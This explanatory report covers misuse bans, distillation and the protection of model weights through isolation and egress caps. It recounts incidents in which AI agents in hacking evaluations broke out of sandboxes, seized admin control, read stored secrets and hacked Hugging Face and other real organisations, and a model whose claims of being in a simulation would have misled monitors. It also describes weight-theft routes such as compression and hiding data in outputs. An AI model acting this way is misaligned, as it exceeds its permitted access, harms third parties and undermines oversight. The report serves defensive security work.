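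Developers have a stronger complaint about deception than about theft. A company that lies about who and where it is has little ground to object when a developer closes its accounts, whether or not the model's answers count as property. Whether the copying was theft matters more for penalties beyond a ban, such as sanctions or lawsuits. Anthropic, one of the accusers, also has its own interests, since it competes with these companies and uses the same findings to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Its attributions rest largely on network addresses and account data that outsiders can't examine, although the US agencies reached similar conclusions.

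### Moving to another model

A ban applies to one company's service, and many groups already use several. The Chinese-speaking phishing group in OpenAI's October 2025 report was researching how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek before OpenAI banned the group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes activity that its operators called "cyber special operations". Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that the accounts had links to Chinese law enforcement. The operators had used ChatGPT to plan influence campaigns and the mass reporting of dissidents. When the model refused to help, related work continued with other tools.

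An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is the most secure alternative for a banned group because no company can close the group's account. How much the group loses by switching depends on how far the open model lags behind the model it was using. A scammer who needs translations and polite messages may lose nothing, but a group that needs a frontier model to find unknown software flaws may lose a great deal, at least until an open model catches up.

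Distillation can speed up that process. If a company trains a model on Claude's answers and then publishes the weights, people Anthropic has banned can use some of Claude's skills, probably without its safeguards. Failing to stop a rival company from distilling Claude can therefore weaken later bans on hackers and fraudsters. It is unclear by how much, because a developer that distils also does a lot of its own training, and outsiders can't easily tell which skills came from distillation.

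### What the number of takedowns leaves out

OpenAI says it disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. A rising total could mean that misuse is growing, detection is improving, or the same groups keep coming back. A marketing company with 172 followers on X also counts the same in that total as a team of state hackers.

Several published cases suggest that investigators find careless groups more easily than careful ones. OpenAI linked a malware developer to Russian-speaking criminals partly because evidence of the work appeared on a Telegram channel. An OpenAI investigator received bulk text messages from a gang in Cambodia. Another user registered for ChatGPT with an email address reportedly also used for phishing. Groups that avoid such mistakes are less likely to appear in threat reports, so the published cases probably make misusers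 look clumsier than they are.

Developers could estimate how many groups they miss by adapting a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, which relies on how many animals are caught twice. Suppose one company finds 40 groups that use both its model and a competitor's, the competitor independently finds 30 such groups, and ten are on both lists. The first company has found a third of the competitor's 30. If it has also found a third of all such groups, there are about 120 (40 × 30 / 10). Together the companies have found 60, so they have missed about 60. The estimate would be too low if the companies tipped each other off or were both good at spotting the same careless groups, because either would increase the overlap. Even so, a rough estimate would be more informative than a count of the groups found.

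Anthropic selected the 832 accounts in its study because it knew enough about each to assess the attacker's techniques. It describes them as a subset of the accounts it banned in that period. For comparison, it banned more than two million accounts in 2025 for all reasons. The study is useful for learning about attackers' methods, but it can't be used to estimate how much misuse there is or how many attackers there are.

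The harm a ban prevents is the hardest to measure because it depends on what the group would have done with its account. Researchers could compare a group's output before and after a ban, as the French agency did when it noticed Stop News posting fewer AI-generated images. But Stop News was also making more videos by then, so counting only images would have exaggerated the ban's effect.

### Cost, delay and shared intelligence

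Bans are still worthwhile even if groups return. A returning group has to get new accounts and change habits that might give it away, and it may have to work with a weaker model for a while. These setbacks matter most to groups with little money or a deadline, such as hackers whose access to a victim's network may soon end. They matter least to companies like those in the advisory. The US agencies say distillation significantly shortens those companies' development time and lowers their training costs, which suggests bans haven't yet made it unprofitable.

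Investigating a group before banning it can also produce useful information. The Russian operators in the October 2026 case used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and their chats gave details of campaigns not previously linked to Russia in public, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. The operators had a motive to exaggerate their successes to their bosses, so some of what they wrote may be untrue. Anthropic followed MiniMax's distillation campaign from data collection to the launch of the finished model.

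Developers share some of this information. After disrupting each of the three hacking operations in its October 2025 report, OpenAI gave industry partners indicators that help others recognise the group. OpenAI and Meta exchanged information about scammers, which led to further investigations and enforcement. A detailed report from Anthropic enabled OpenAI to discover that the A2Z group had moved to Claude. Anthropic has also published some results from its 832 cases through Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which reaches defenders outside the AI industry. Developers receive information from others too, and *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources among the ways Anthropic finds misuse.

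According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House plans to give American AI companies information about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the plan will frighten China's AI labs. Sharing this information should make it harder for a group to move from one participating company to another, but it doesn't stop the group from using open-weight models or companies that don't take part.

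Collecting intelligence can also conflict with stopping the harm. The longer a developer watches an account, the more of the group's other accounts and victims it can identify, and an immediate ban might warn the rest of the group. But the group can keep using the model in the meantime. Anthropic's ten days of staggered bans in the espionage case were one compromise. For distillation, the harm from waiting is measurable. At the peak rate of the campaign by Alibaba's affiliates, each extra day of observation would have given them nearly 3 million more exchanges.

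## How does network isolation protect weights, and where has isolation failed?

A group that stole a model's weights could run the model without an account, so an account ban would not affect the group. Such theft is hard to prevent partly because a developer keeps copies of the weights in many places.

During training, the chips in a training cluster collectively hold the weights. The cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the current weights, to storage systems so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Researchers load unreleased models onto other machines to test them, and OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes unreleased weights as "paramount to protect". Finished models go to inference servers, often in several data centres. Staff laptops don't need to hold the weights, but they hold logins that can give access to them. Much of the hardware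 belongs to cloud companies, some of which also sell access to the models.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and finds that attackers have already used the vast majority of them in the real world. The table gives an example from each category and a barrier that would help against it.

| RAND's category | Example | A barrier that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Attacking software that lacks the latest fixes | Separate network zones |
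| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Physical security keys, approval by two people |
| Undermining the access controls | Using a flaw in the login system itself | A second, independent control |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a less protected copy of the weights | Fewer copies, encryption |
| AI-specific attacks | Sending a prompt that makes a server run the attacker's code | Isolation of the inference server |
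| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up signals that equipment gives off | Shielding and physical distance |
| Physical access | Breaking into a building | Guards, encrypted storage |
| Supply chain | Tampering with software the developer uses | Checks on code and suppliers |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing staff | Approval by two people |

RAND concluded that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't protect against the others. It judged eight of the 38 attack methods feasible for state hackers but probably not for anyone less capable. Some of the others are cheap. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

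### Barriers around the weights

Two developers have described their defences in enough detail to show how such barriers fit together. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a step on Anthropic's own scale and isn't the same as RAND's SL3. OpenAI described its newer measures in August and September 2026, while preparing to release GPT-6 Astra.

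Both companies divide their networks into zones and let only certain machines connect across each boundary. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the attacker gets into the zone with the office laptops but still has to find a way into the zone with the weights. Zones therefore mainly hinder the middle of an attack, when an intruder moves from machine to machine.

A network can hinder the last step of weight theft, sending the weights out, by blocking every outgoing connection except those to a list of permitted destinations. An intruder who has found the weights then can't send them directly to a rented server. Anthropic now sets its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But a permitted destination can become a way out if it can pass data on elsewhere. Anthropic also caps how much data can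 leave, which makes a file as large as a model's weights slow to steal.

Other controls limit what any one person can do. An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. If an engineer needs the weights for four hours a week, a thief who hijacks the engineer's account can reach them without getting a colleague's approval only during those hours, or about 2% of the week, rather than at any time, as permanent permission would allow.

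The two-person rule offers less protection against a dishonest engineer, who can give a plausible reason for access and then misuse it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard counts anyone who has access to systems that process the weights, or can request it, as a "sophisticated insider". It doesn't claim to stop these insiders, or governments that target Anthropic specifically. The engineers best placed to steal the weights are therefore outside the standard's scope, though the rule makes theft harder for them too.

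Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on staff machines, so malware that an employee downloads won't start. Anthropic expects this control, together with software that monitors for attacks, to block less sophisticated malware. A skilled attacker might instead exploit a flaw in an approved program.

Anthropic also requires cryptographic signatures on changes to its most sensitive code, and extra reviews for some of those changes. These requirements make it harder for someone with a stolen login to add code that copies the weights. To save time, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

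Anthropic says it has more than 100 security controls, including decoys, which are systems or files that exist only to attract intruders. Decoys raise few false alarms because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to access one.

### Encryption, partners and full disconnection

Encryption protects a checkpoint in storage, because a thief who copies the file also needs the key. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened control over who could use them. It also limited Astra's use inside the company at first, and required the model to pass behavioural tests before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

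Ordinary encryption doesn't protect weights while they are in use. A chip can't calculate with encrypted weights at a useful speed, so an inference server has to decrypt them first. An intruder who controls the server may then be able to read them from memory.

Confidential computing attempts to close that gap. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. Before the owner releases the key, the hardware proves that it is genuine and running approved software. This would be especially useful on rented machines, where the cloud company's staff control the computer but don't need to see the weights. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls confidential computing a promising emerging technology for protecting weights, and says that adapting such controls to AI at scale will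 take research and investment. OpenAI's account of the Astra measures mentions encryption but not confidential computing.

Any company that holds the weights on a developer's behalf needs similar protection. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to use equivalent controls, including multi-person approval, separation from other systems, and defences against dishonest staff. Outsiders may also be able to use a model through a partner's systems without obtaining its weights. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic reportedly 'lost control' of its most dangerous AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that an outside group used the restricted Claude Mythos through a contractor's environment. The report concerned use of the model, not theft of its weights, and Anthropic was investigating.

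The strictest barrier is an air gap, in which the machines have no connection to any outside network. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks. An air gap stops ordinary remote theft, but an insider can still carry data out. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors also includes attacks on air-gapped networks.

A developer could in principle air-gap a model that is in training or used only on a closed site. It can't air-gap the copies that serve the public, because they have to receive prompts and return answers. RAND notes that the need for constant availability limits how far a commercial model can be isolated.

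Partial isolation is still possible. Most uses of a model don't require anyone to read its weights, so RAND recommends interfaces that resist copying. For example, a program could submit a prompt and receive text but have no command for requesting the weight file. An intruder who took over the program would still have to attack the inference server to reach the weights. But any interface must let answers out, and someone who controlled the server could try to hide pieces of the weights in them.

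### Why researchers want connections

Isolation also slows research. A programmer testing a model may need to install a software library, look something up online or copy results to a colleague's machine. On a strictly isolated network, each of these requires an approved route or a person who moves the data by hand. An experiment that used to start in minutes may have to wait for a security review.

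The research environment that failed in July 2026 was a compromise of this kind. OpenAI ran its models' commands in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Some tasks needed software packages, so OpenAI gave the sandboxes access to an internal service that supplied them. This was safer than letting every sandbox download directly from the public internet, but the service itself had an internet connection, which left the sandboxes an indirect route to the outside.

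Security also takes people away from other work. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked in security or closely related roles. In the spring of 2026, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because staff were using so many AI agents.

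### OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. It ran both as agents, with some safeguards switched off, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents got out to the internet through the package service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the exercises. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

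OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. In training runs that May, agents had already used the package service to leave messages for one another, and by 26 May they had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity around that time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people who later handled the security response did not understand its significance.

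On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning of the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the package service. On 5 July, responders took the service offline after discovering that agents had gained administrator control of it. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and had a rebuilt version running by the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild.

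The main intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and ended it without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

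OpenAI itself noticed unusual activity inside its research network on 19 July. Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. OpenAI took more than 11 days to notice that agents were back on the internet, and noticed only because they had turned to its own systems.

The hours after the alert are the most worrying part of the timeline for anyone protecting weights. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. Attackers with such credentials might be able to interfere with the alarms meant to expose them.

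The public account of the network's defences during the incident comes mainly from OpenAI, though the security company CrowdStrike helped it check its main findings. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the same day as OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but they studied why the models behaved as they did.

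### Four cases involving Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The tests were hacking exercises with fictional targets, and the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, had left the environments connected to the internet, so Claude did not have to break out of them to reach the real systems.

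The three cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In the most serious, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and had found all three cases by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

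That review missed a fourth case because its automated search overlooked some runs that also had internet access. The case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from testing and training, using an automated first pass to select 9.2 million for Claude to examine. This wider search found no other case as serious.

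| Isolation failure | When it began | Who noticed | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, during training | By 26 May 2026 | An internal team, in late May | Short, but the warning had little effect |
| OpenAI, after the rebuild | 8 July 2026 | OpenAI's security tool, on 19 July | More than 11 days |
| Claude, first three cases | April 2026 for the earliest | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | About three months for the earliest |
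| Claude, fourth case | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | About seven months |

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It changed its assessment in September, after a closer analysis showed that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly to complete their task. Both explanations matter for security, because closing the connection would have prevented any harm outside, and more cautious models would have made the open connection less dangerous.

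The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August, but its testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so it wasn't a failure of isolation. Axios reports that Meta's models have also hacked real systems during testing before release.

### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI responded on 20 July by blocking ExploitGym and initially denying all outgoing network access to workloads in that research environment. It later removed the package service from the environment. By 23 July, it had locked down the weights of the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model responsible.

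On 29 July, however, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family that was still in occasional use. A developer can't secure a copy it has overlooked, and RAND lists less protected copies as one of the routes to theft. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. Changing keys is a sensible precaution after intruders have read stored secrets, and doesn't show that anyone had obtained the old keys.

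The repairs slowed research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

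Concern about Astra added to the delay. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet its stricter rules on isolation, network access and protection of the weights. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, although a different model from the same family was involved in the events inside OpenAI's network on 19 July.

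Under the new rules, high-risk code runs in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. These layers are meant to stop an intruder who takes over one machine or service from reaching the internet or another internal network. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent a compromised machine from changing its own network restrictions, because agents had created new public entry points to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

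OpenAI also expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after using knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would catch a different kind of attack. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

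Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now has a classifier that blocks an action in real time if a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. A review of its recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandboxes to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find several configuration mistakes that models had used. Anthropic was still fixing them at the end of August.

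Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the earlier cases. The live monitors caught them reliably, but a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because of the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Network logs are a useful check because they record where traffic went, regardless of how the model explained it.

### What the failures mean for weights

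Neither company has reported a theft of weights in these cases. Reports that a model "escaped" refer to the agents' commands, which ran in a sandbox and reached other companies' computers. The weights that produced those commands stayed on the developer's inference servers. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three cases it disclosed in July.

The Claude cases are weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights, because the test machines were separate from its sensitive internal systems and had no access to them. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July cases. Much of its security effort that spring had gone into those internal systems, and by its own account, "What this work missed was evaluations". The cases do show that two specialist companies could wrongly believe for months that a connection was closed.

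OpenAI's case is more relevant to weights, because the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read hundreds of secrets. OpenAI reports that customer data and its products were unaffected, but it doesn't say whether any of those secrets could have given access to weights, which is the most important gap in its account. If the keys to the checkpoints were on a separate system with its own approvals, the agents may never have been close to getting the weights. Otherwise, the weights may have stayed safe partly because the agents were looking for something else.

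Those agents were also easier to notice than a careful thief would be. They set off an alert in June and crashed a service in July, yet still had time to regain internet access and use it. Someone stealing weights would have good reason to avoid both mistakes, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. But a developer probably guards its stored checkpoints more closely than a sandbox, so an intruder might set off other alarms there.

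Developers can reduce this uncertainty by testing their barriers instead of trusting the configuration. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. Developers should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is building automated tools that use its own models to attack its isolation continuously. A failed attempt shows only that this model found no route with the time and tools it had, so developers need to repeat the test for each more capable model and whenever they change the network.

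## How do limits on outbound traffic hinder weight theft?

An intruder who has taken over an inference server still has to move the weights out of the data centre. A leading model's weights take up a terabyte (TB, or 1,000 gigabytes) or more, while an answer of a thousand tokens takes up about two kilobytes. A developer can therefore set an egress limit, a cap on how much data leaves the data centre each day, that is high enough for customers' answers but low enough that stealing the full weights would take a long time. The limit works even if the intruder controls every machine behind it, as long as the intruder can't change the limit.

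### From a forum post to Anthropic's servers

Greenblatt (2024) worked through the idea in detail in the forum post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, while assuming that others had already thought of it. The most ambitious version would cap a model's total lifetime output at less than the size of its weights, so that even a patient thief could never collect them all. To show this might be possible, Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for each of eight billion people. At 100,000 tokens a book, that is 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If compression reduced each token to a tenth of a bit, the books would take up about 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights.

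That level of compression was optimistic. In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger got below one bit per token, but at one bit per token the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights. The ratio of text to weights also looks worse now than in Greenblatt's example. A commenter on a later forum post, *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), estimated from public figures that a large data centre sends out 1–10 TB of text a day, the same range as the size of a frontier model's weights.

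Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the scheme would cheaply ensure that a thief had to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that upload limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

Anthropic has adopted the more modest version. In May 2025, it said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of its ASL-3 protections. It expected to lower the limits over time until it was very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, but gave no figure for the limits then in place. Setting them had already forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect intrusions. Anthropic has since blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, which leaves fewer routes for a cap to cover but doesn't show how low the caps are.

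### The cap and the alarm

Anthropic's controls include a limit on the rate of outbound traffic and monitoring for unusual traffic, which security systems can then block. The rate limit slows a theft whether or not anyone has noticed it. Without it, the weights may be gone before anyone responds to an alert. Monitoring is also necessary because a patient thief would eventually get all the weights if the rate limit were the only control.

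An alarm on outbound traffic has to tolerate normal variation. Suppose a data centre sends out 1,000 GB on an average day and the total often varies by 10%. If the alarm ignores changes of that size, a thief can add 50 GB a day and have a terabyte in 20 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that odd traffic is easier to spot on inference servers because they do a single, predictable job, but warns that demand for answers varies a great deal, which could hide a thief.

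Variation in traffic also requires a higher cap. If the busiest hour has three times the average traffic, an hourly cap has to allow about 125 GB. At that rate, a thief could take a terabyte in eight hours. To prevent this, a developer can use a running allowance, which permits short bursts but limits the total over a day.

Equipment to monitor traffic crossing a data centre's boundary should be affordable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that devices to tap this traffic would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Cankaya is interested in checking what AI data centres are used for, but a traffic alarm needs access to the same cables.

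### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

How much time a cap needs to buy depends on how quickly the developer can respond. In their 2025 paper on inference servers, Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft:

- A fast theft is over before people can intervene. For example, an intruder might control 10,000 servers and have each of them send out a ten-thousandth of the weights. With a 1 TB model, each server would send only 100 megabytes, which takes eight seconds at 100 megabits per second.
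- An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so the security team has a chance to notice and stop it.
- A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may be outdated by the time the thief has all of it.

The cap has to apply to the data centre's total traffic. If a thief split the weights across 10,000 servers, as in the example, a limit on each server would have to be extremely low to stop the theft.

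A cap mainly slows a theft from fast to intermediate speed, and the outcome then depends on detection. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident gives some idea of real response times, although the agents weren't stealing weights. Responders took more than five and a half hours to start stopping the tests in June, and OpenAI took more than 11 days to notice the renewed breakout in July. If stealing a model took one day, a response after 11 days would come ten days too late, while a response after five and a half hours would stop the thief with less than a quarter of the file, which is probably worth far less than the whole.

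### How long would a theft take?

The time in days is the size of the stolen copy divided by the amount of outbound data the thief can use each day:

days = *size* / (*permitted traffic per day* × *share the thief controls*).

Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of traffic a day. A thief who controls all the traffic could take the whole model in one day. The other rows of the table change one or more of these figures by a factor of ten.

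| Case | Data to send | Permitted per day | Thief's share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | All | 1 day |
| Tenfold lower cap | 1,000 GB | 100 GB | All | 10 days |
| Thief controls a tenth of the traffic | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 10% | 10 days |
| Lower cap and smaller share | 1,000 GB | 100 GB | 10% | 100 days |
| Weights compressed tenfold | 100 GB | 1,000 GB | All | 2.4 hours |
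| All three changes | 100 GB | 100 GB | 10% | 10 days |

The one-day figure is a worst case because it assumes the thief uses all the permitted traffic. That would leave no room for customers' answers, and a commenter on the 2026 forum post suggested that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only a small share of the traffic. The developer can't be sure how small that share will be, but it can calculate the worst case from the cap and the size of the smallest useful copy.

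### Compressing the weights

The smallest useful copy of a model may be much smaller than the original. Developers routinely compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models still have to answer quickly. A thief can compress the weights much further, then recover some of the lost performance by training the model more on other machines.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this approach on small public models. They divided the weights into short groups, sorted similar groups into clusters, and stored only which cluster each group belonged to. They then repeated this on the remaining errors, up to four times. For Qwen2-1.5B, this reduced storage from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they describe as 16-fold compression, although the ratio is closer to 14. After further training on a billion tokens, the compressed model scored 54.9% on a broad multiple-choice test, compared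 with 56.5% for the original.

The results for a larger model were worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight, Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it received only a twentieth as much further training. The paper also suggests that Llama 3 70B might be compressible 160-fold, but that figure comes from comparing the compressed weights with the originals, without a full evaluation of the compressed model. Compression would also help a thief less if the developer already stored the weights compactly. Going from 4 bits per weight to 1.15, for example, shrinks them only about 3.5-fold.

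Developers have few good ways to prevent this compression. Brown, Rivera and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but the gain was only 3–10%. They also tried rotating some of the weights at regular intervals, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but means pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They could undo the rotation fairly easily for a single layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder, so the method might still delay a slow theft.

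### Compressing the answers

A developer can lower the cap without turning customers away if it compresses their answers. Greenblatt suggested using two data centres. The inner one holds the valuable model and sends out compressed answers, and the outer one decompresses them and passes them to users. The outer data centre needs a weaker model to do this, so the developer has to choose one whose theft it could tolerate.

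The weaker model compresses the answers by predicting them. Both data centres run it on the same text, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Arithmetic coding then uses about −log₂ *p* bits for a token with probability *p*, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten. Without prediction, each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 would take nearly 17 bits.

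*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much space this and two more drastic methods save. The last column of the table shows the worst-case time to steal a 1 TB model if the answers originally took up 1,000 GB a day and the developer lowered the cap to match the savings.

| Method | Tested on | Share of original size | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|---|
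| Prediction by a general model | Real conversations with chatbots | 0.18 | 5.6 days |
| Prediction by a model adapted to the topic | The same conversations | 0.09 | 11 days |
| A short rewrite of the answer, then prediction | Competition mathematics | 0.039 | 26 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Mathematics, science and code | 0.0006–0.0037 | 9 months to 4.6 years |

The second method looks the most practical because users receive exactly the same text. It also works almost as well if the system chooses the topic from the prompt alone, with a compressed size of 0.10. However, both data centres must calculate identical probabilities, because small differences between chips or software can accumulate and make an answer impossible to decode.

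Rewriting changes the answer the user receives. When the researchers generated several versions of an answer, the most compressible one was about as accurate as one chosen at random. That comparison doesn't show whether rewritten answers are as accurate as the originals, and the researchers didn't check whether rewriting made answers less clear or less useful for learning.

With the last method, a small model drafts an answer and asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions about it. An identical copy of the small model in the inner data centre can generate the same questions, so only the ten one-bit replies have to leave. On easier sets of problems, the small model then solved 23–72% of those that it had got wrong but a larger model could solve. On harder sets, it solved 7–38%.

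Even these results overstate how well the method works. The large model was given the correct answers before it replied, and the small model often did nearly as well by answering its own questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 19.1% of its errors alone and 23.3% with the large model's help. The forum post that accompanies the paper says the method isn't ready for production.

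A thief who compresses the weights can cancel out much of what the developer gains by compressing text. If both achieve a factor of ten, the worst case is again one day. Compressing text still helps the developer, because a thief can compress the weights either way, and without the lower cap the theft would take 2.4 hours. Two of the five researchers behind the paper work at Anthropic, which suggests the company is interested in the approach but isn't evidence that it compresses its own traffic this way.

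### The SL5 Task Force's guidance

An intruder with enough control of a network may be able to change a limit set in software. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants hardware to enforce the limit. The task force is a non-profit that works with security staff from AI developers, government and data-centre companies on ways to reach RAND's highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its preliminary draft.

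The draft places every machine that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. Hardware restricts how much data can leave the enclave in a given time. Organisations would add monitoring and traffic analysis, but the physical limit is meant to hold even if these fail. Greenblatt proposed a similar design, in which the outgoing cables physically can't carry the weights quickly and have several independent meters on them, preferably from different manufacturers.

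The draft tells each organisation to set its own cap, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. This assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. Where they aren't, the draft calls for other controls. To keep the outgoing data small, it suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave. It also suggests having the strongest model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

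These suggestions suit a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the task force's main case. The draft describes a network with no outside connection and no public service. A developer serving millions of customers could use the same hardware but would have to set the cap far higher.

### What gets around a cap

Developers sometimes have to send model weights between data centres. If a company with a cap of 100 GB a day wanted to copy a new 1 TB model to ten other data centres, the transfer would take 100 days. The company would probably make an exception, and a thief could then disguise a theft as another approved transfer. The SL5 draft instead requires transfers above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. That could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the machines normally exchange updates constantly. The task force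 mentions a daily exchange of drives as a speculative solution and lists the problem as an open question.

The volume of answers is also growing, particularly as models produce more than text. Brown, Rivera and colleagues modelled a theft of 3.6 TB of weights, roughly the size they assumed for GPT-4. In their model, the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts and can hide stolen data in up to a tenth of what each account receives. The table shows how long the theft would take at those upper limits.

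| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The last column assumes very severe compression, which would probably damage the model. But the increase from text to video makes a much bigger difference than the compression. Brown, Rivera and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from the machines that assemble the final output, so that the servers holding its weights need to send out only text. The servers holding a separate video model's weights would still have a much higher cap.

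A cap on a data centre's outbound traffic also covers only that site. If ten sites each allow 100 GB a day, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different part of the weights from each and collect 1,000 GB a day. So the developer has to consider the total across all the sites it uses, including those owned by cloud companies.

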